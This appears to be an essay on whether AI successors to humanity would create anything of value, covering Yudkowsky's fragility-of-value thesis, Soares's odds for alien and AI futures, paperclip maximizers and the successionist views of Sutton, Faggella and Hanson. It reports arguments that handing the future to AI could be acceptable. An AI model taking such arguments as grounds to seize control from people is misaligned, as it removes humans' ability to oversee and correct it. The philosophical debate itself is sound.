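Suppose the team that surveyed the alien galaxy visits another, where a paperclip maximizer has finished its work. After a century among the gas creatures, the team might have learned that what looked like drifting was a kind of conversation. In the paperclip galaxy, they learn how the agent took the stars apart and why it chose a particular alloy, but it made every choice to produce more paperclips. They never find anyone who enjoys the paperclips, because the agent's goal didn't require anyone to.

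One reader of an essay by Yudkowsky asked how an agent that had mastered nuclear fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets could be dull. Such an agent might well fascinate engineers, but it would abandon these skills as soon as they stopped helping it make paperclips, and it would turn most of its galaxy into paperclips.

### How one missing value could ruin a galaxy

Yudkowsky called value "fragile" in a 2009 essay, arguing that nearly every future would contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherited human values in detail. This prediction would be unimportant if only paperclip maximizers turned out badly.

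He first observes that we care about several things at once and that losing one of them can spoil the rest. A mind that shared almost all our values but not our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feelings we value but not care whether they correspond to anything. It would feel that it had made a discovery, fallen in love or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy the discoveries.

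A simple formula shows why this matters. Score a future from 0 to 1 for conscious experience (C), novelty (N) and contact with reality (R). Suppose that C and R are 0.9 but N is only 0.01. If we average the scores, the future still looks fairly good:

(0.9 + 0.01 + 0.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.60

If we multiply them, hardly anything remains:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.008

Yudkowsky doesn't offer a formula, and he says that only some losses would be this serious. But his argument works only if value behaves more like the product than the average.

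The next step is that other minds won't necessarily share these values, however useful they were to our ancestors. Boredom is his main example. Any intelligent agent needs to try new things, in case one of them is better than what it already does. However, it may not need to try them for long. Suppose an agent will make N choices among a few options whose quality never changes. Good strategies spend a number of trials on the inferior options that grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N. If we take the natural logarithm itself as the number, we get

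1,000 choices: about 7 trials, or 0.7%

1,000,000 choices: about 14 trials, or 0.0014%

The agent then repeats the best option it has found. Humans get tired of their favourite restaurant even when they are sure it is the best in town. Yudkowsky thinks this wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how we evolved. An agent in a changing world would have to explore longer, and one reader suggested that evolution might more easily produce a creature that never stops exploring than one that stops at the right time.

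The last step is that a mind without a value has no reason to acquire it, just as a paperclip maximizer has no reason to change its goal. If a mind that lacked boredom controlled the universe, nothing would try to bring novelty back.

Yudkowsky's entry on cosmopolitan value extends the claim to the values of people with very wide sympathies. He suggests the name "Fragility of Cosmopolitan Value" for the thesis that agents with random goals would not achieve even a tiny fraction of the value the universe's resources make possible. He means this to hold even if we judged the result with complete understanding and a very embracing attitude.

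The first step is open to dispute. A reader of the 2009 essay didn't accept that endless repetition of one excellent experience would be so bad, and someone who thinks only pleasure matters might consider it ideal. The word "random" also does a lot of work. Evolution didn't draw our goals from a hat, and companies don't choose an AI's goals that way either. A comment on the essay gives rough chances that two kinds of mind would have something like three human traits:

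| | Evolved aliens | A paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| A wish for steady novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

These are guesses, but they show that the thesis could be true of random goals and much less true of the minds we are likely to meet.

### Soares's guesses about aliens and AIs

Soares defended the cosmopolitan version in the 2023 essay that led to his exchange with Christiano about respect for weak beings. He wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to feel alien satisfaction when they get what they want. But he says this dream is "written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars". A queen of alien ants might not care about our desires, even though we wish her well. In one of his parables, an AI kills everything and fills the universe with puppet shows that are all different but have no audience.

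In a longer essay from 2022, which Rob Bensinger helped him expand, Soares compares how good the future would be depending on who shaped it. He thinks it would be best under a superintelligence that shared our ideals, and much worse under unaided humans. He expects it to be much worse again under a typical alien species, though he is less sure of this, and worst of all under an AI with the wrong goals. He also thinks giving up superintelligence forever would be a catastrophe, so he is not defending the human species as it is.

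He sorts futures into several grades. A strong utopia achieves at least 95% of the possible value, and a weak utopia is at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as one full of people about as happy as a fairly happy person in 2022. "Meh" futures are worse than that but no worse than an empty universe. He gives odds for two cases in which humans never build superintelligence. In one, nobody interferes with them. In the other, he allows a 50% chance that aliens overrun them, a 30% chance that a badly designed alien AI does, and a 20% chance that they keep control. As percentages, his odds are roughly these:

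| Outcome | Nobody interferes | Others may overrun humans |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | 3% | 21% |
| Meh, with much conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Meh, with little or none | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 1% | 3% |

We can use these figures to estimate how he rates the aliens. If the alien AI never produces a pretty good future, the chance that the aliens themselves do so is about

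(0.212 − 0.2 × 0.027) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.41

The same calculation gives them a combined chance of only a few per cent for the two kinds of utopia. These results are very rough, since he rounded the odds and calls his own numbers off-the-cuff. But they do show that he isn't hostile to aliens. He thinks an alien civilisation could easily be as good as a universe of contented people, and that humanity could do much better.

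He even looks forward to meeting aliens who would happily lay eggs in our corpses if a treaty didn't protect us. He would be charmed by them but would still prefer humans to control any particular galaxy. He denies that this is parochial because, on his view, being cosmopolitan doesn't mean averaging the preferences of every possible agent. If the ants were about to destroy a gentler and more primitive species, we should not care less about the victims to compromise with the ants.

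Much of his pessimism about AI comes from his view of consciousness. He gives odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are conscious, unless his theory contains a huge mistake, which he thinks is about 25% likely. If people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, he is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. Hanson, by contrast, thinks joy and happiness are probably common. Which prediction is right could easily determine whether a machine civilisation would be worth having.

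### When both sides know the facts

The dispute is harder to describe as a disagreement about predictions when a civilisation is neither obviously wonderful nor obviously empty. In Yudkowsky's 2009 story *Three Worlds Collide*, one alien species eats its conscious children. It has a literature and strong moral feelings, and it regards eating the children as the essence of goodness. A second species has freed itself from suffering and wants to free everyone else, which would mean altering humans to stop them feeling pain.

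A human who understood the first species completely would find a great deal to admire and something unbearable. One reader thought the story contradicted the fragility thesis, because the humans care very much what happens to the aliens' children even though the aliens inherited nothing from human morality. Another replied that the aliens stand for differences among humans. Yudkowsky could also say that beings can matter without making their world good. A civilisation in which billions of children die in agony matters to us largely because it is so terrible.

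That answers the charge of contradiction, but it leaves a choice that facts alone don't settle. Two cosmopolitans might know everything about the child-eaters and still disagree about whether the universe was better for containing them. They might also disagree about whether the second species would improve humans by removing their pain. Both disagreements are about what is worth having, even if further reflection would resolve them.

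A civilisation of crystals might trade, tell stories and remember a long history without being conscious. In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky says that a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be". Soares finds it plausible that humans would, on reflection, strongly prefer the crystals to an empty universe, and might not mind very much that their new friends had no experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree on every fact about the crystals and still value them differently.

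Such a difference could change what we should do. Suppose two people agree that a proposed successor has a 10% chance of creating a rich, conscious civilisation, a 60% chance of creating something like the crystals, and a 30% chance of creating paperclips. They value the first at 100 and the last at 0, and they both think that a future under human control would be worth 30. If one gives the crystals no value and the other gives them 50, they rate the successor as follows:

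0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 10

0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 40

The first person would keep humans in control and the second would hand over to the successor, although their predictions are identical.

Sutton's complaint about entitlement isn't a prediction either. A person could expect successors to waste the universe and still think that one species on one planet has no right to decide the universe's future. Yudkowsky's prediction about what we would feel if we "really understood" depends on what counts as understanding. Someone who came to love the paperclips might have become wiser, as the galaxy-sized version of Joe Carlsmith claims to be, or his mind might have gone wrong.

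So Yudkowsky is right about the people he has in mind, who imagine a lively machine civilisation and would hate a future of paperclips. For others, learning the facts would resolve only part of the disagreement.

### Is the paperclip example fair?

Christiano thought Soares had misunderstood Hanson and Sutton, and he tried to restate their position. In his version, humans would prefer a universe arranged in their way, but they shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for it or keep AIs as slaves forever. After all, we would hate that if we were in the AIs' position, and we have benefited from changes that our ancestors would sometimes have prevented. Someone who holds this view can object that the paperclip example refutes it only if one assumes that AIs would create something sterile.

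The complaint is fair, because the example was designed to be sterile. The puppet shows are a better test because they are at least complicated, but Soares also stipulates that nobody watches them. Comparisons with children have the opposite fault, because parents who are baffled by their daughter's music already know that she has feelings, while whether an AI has them is one of the things we need to find out.

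Even a silly goal might produce lives worth living. *Varieties of Doom* discusses a fictional AI, CelestAI, whose makers tell it to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It turns humans into ponies and creates companions for them who are full people and matter as much as anyone. CelestAI has a reason to create these companions because its goal refers to human satisfaction. But a paperclip maximizer might create conscious workers if they were useful, and would get rid of them when they no longer were.

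Some advocates of succession accept that the successor would have to be good. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco in 2025. According to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. Yudkowsky could accept that aim and still say that nobody knows how to build such a successor. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that at a later symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said AI could just be a tool to help humans flourish. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

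Critics object to both the risk and the attitude. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton said that our understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that people who wanted this were playing dice with humanity's future. Another critic imagines a man who offers to replace a forest with greener, plastic plants and more birds, which are actually drones. The offer sounds foolish because no list of a forest's good features captures everything we like about it. A reader answered that we could imagine a real forest with giant trees, more species and no mosquitoes. The reader would be delighted if such a forest existed, but not if it replaced every other one.

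Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why successionism appeals to people who work on AI. Believing that your work may lead to disaster is painful, and a theory that makes you a hero helping history along would relieve the pain. This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the successors. People who would be replaced also have a motive for thinking that their successors would be worthless.

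### What we could find out

Part of the question is how far training determines what a mind will want later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or have sex with contraception. In a discussion of Hanson's article, Falk Lieder replied that both were predictable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and we should expect new products to set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that one could hardly have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries in the same way.

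Researchers could test this by training many AIs, writing down beforehand what each would pursue in unfamiliar conditions, and checking the results. If the forecasts were usually right, developers would have a better chance of passing on the values they chose. But accurate forecasts wouldn't be enough, because an AI might predictably pursue something dreadful. Maarten Boudry offers dogs as another kind of evidence, since breeders made them friendly by controlling which ones reproduced. This suggests that selection can produce gentle creatures while humans remain in charge, but it is weaker evidence of what an animal would do if it controlled a galaxy.

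Researchers could also test whether different minds keep looking for new things when they no longer need to. They could give AIs with different training plenty of resources and no further task, and see whether they settled into a single activity. Continued variety would be evidence against the claim that a wish for novelty is peculiar to humans, unless the AIs had learned it from human writing. As with the puppet shows, though, it wouldn't prove that anybody was enjoying the variety.

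To judge whether a civilisation of strange minds was valuable, we would need a much better theory of consciousness. Soares warns against relying on behaviour, and gives the example of a dog that sneezes. It sneezes for the same reasons as a human, but we can't infer that it then says to itself, "I sneezed." If consciousness depends on something that happens after the outward response, an AI could respond as we do without being conscious. With a theory that explained why humans have experiences and made successful predictions about brains we can study, we could learn more about an alien galaxy than by any amount of watching it from outside.

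A civilisation's ability to survive would be much weaker evidence of its value. Daniel Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* introduces an interview in which Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace our present order. Hanson may be right about who will last, but bacteria have lasted for billions of years, and a paperclip maximizer might last even longer.
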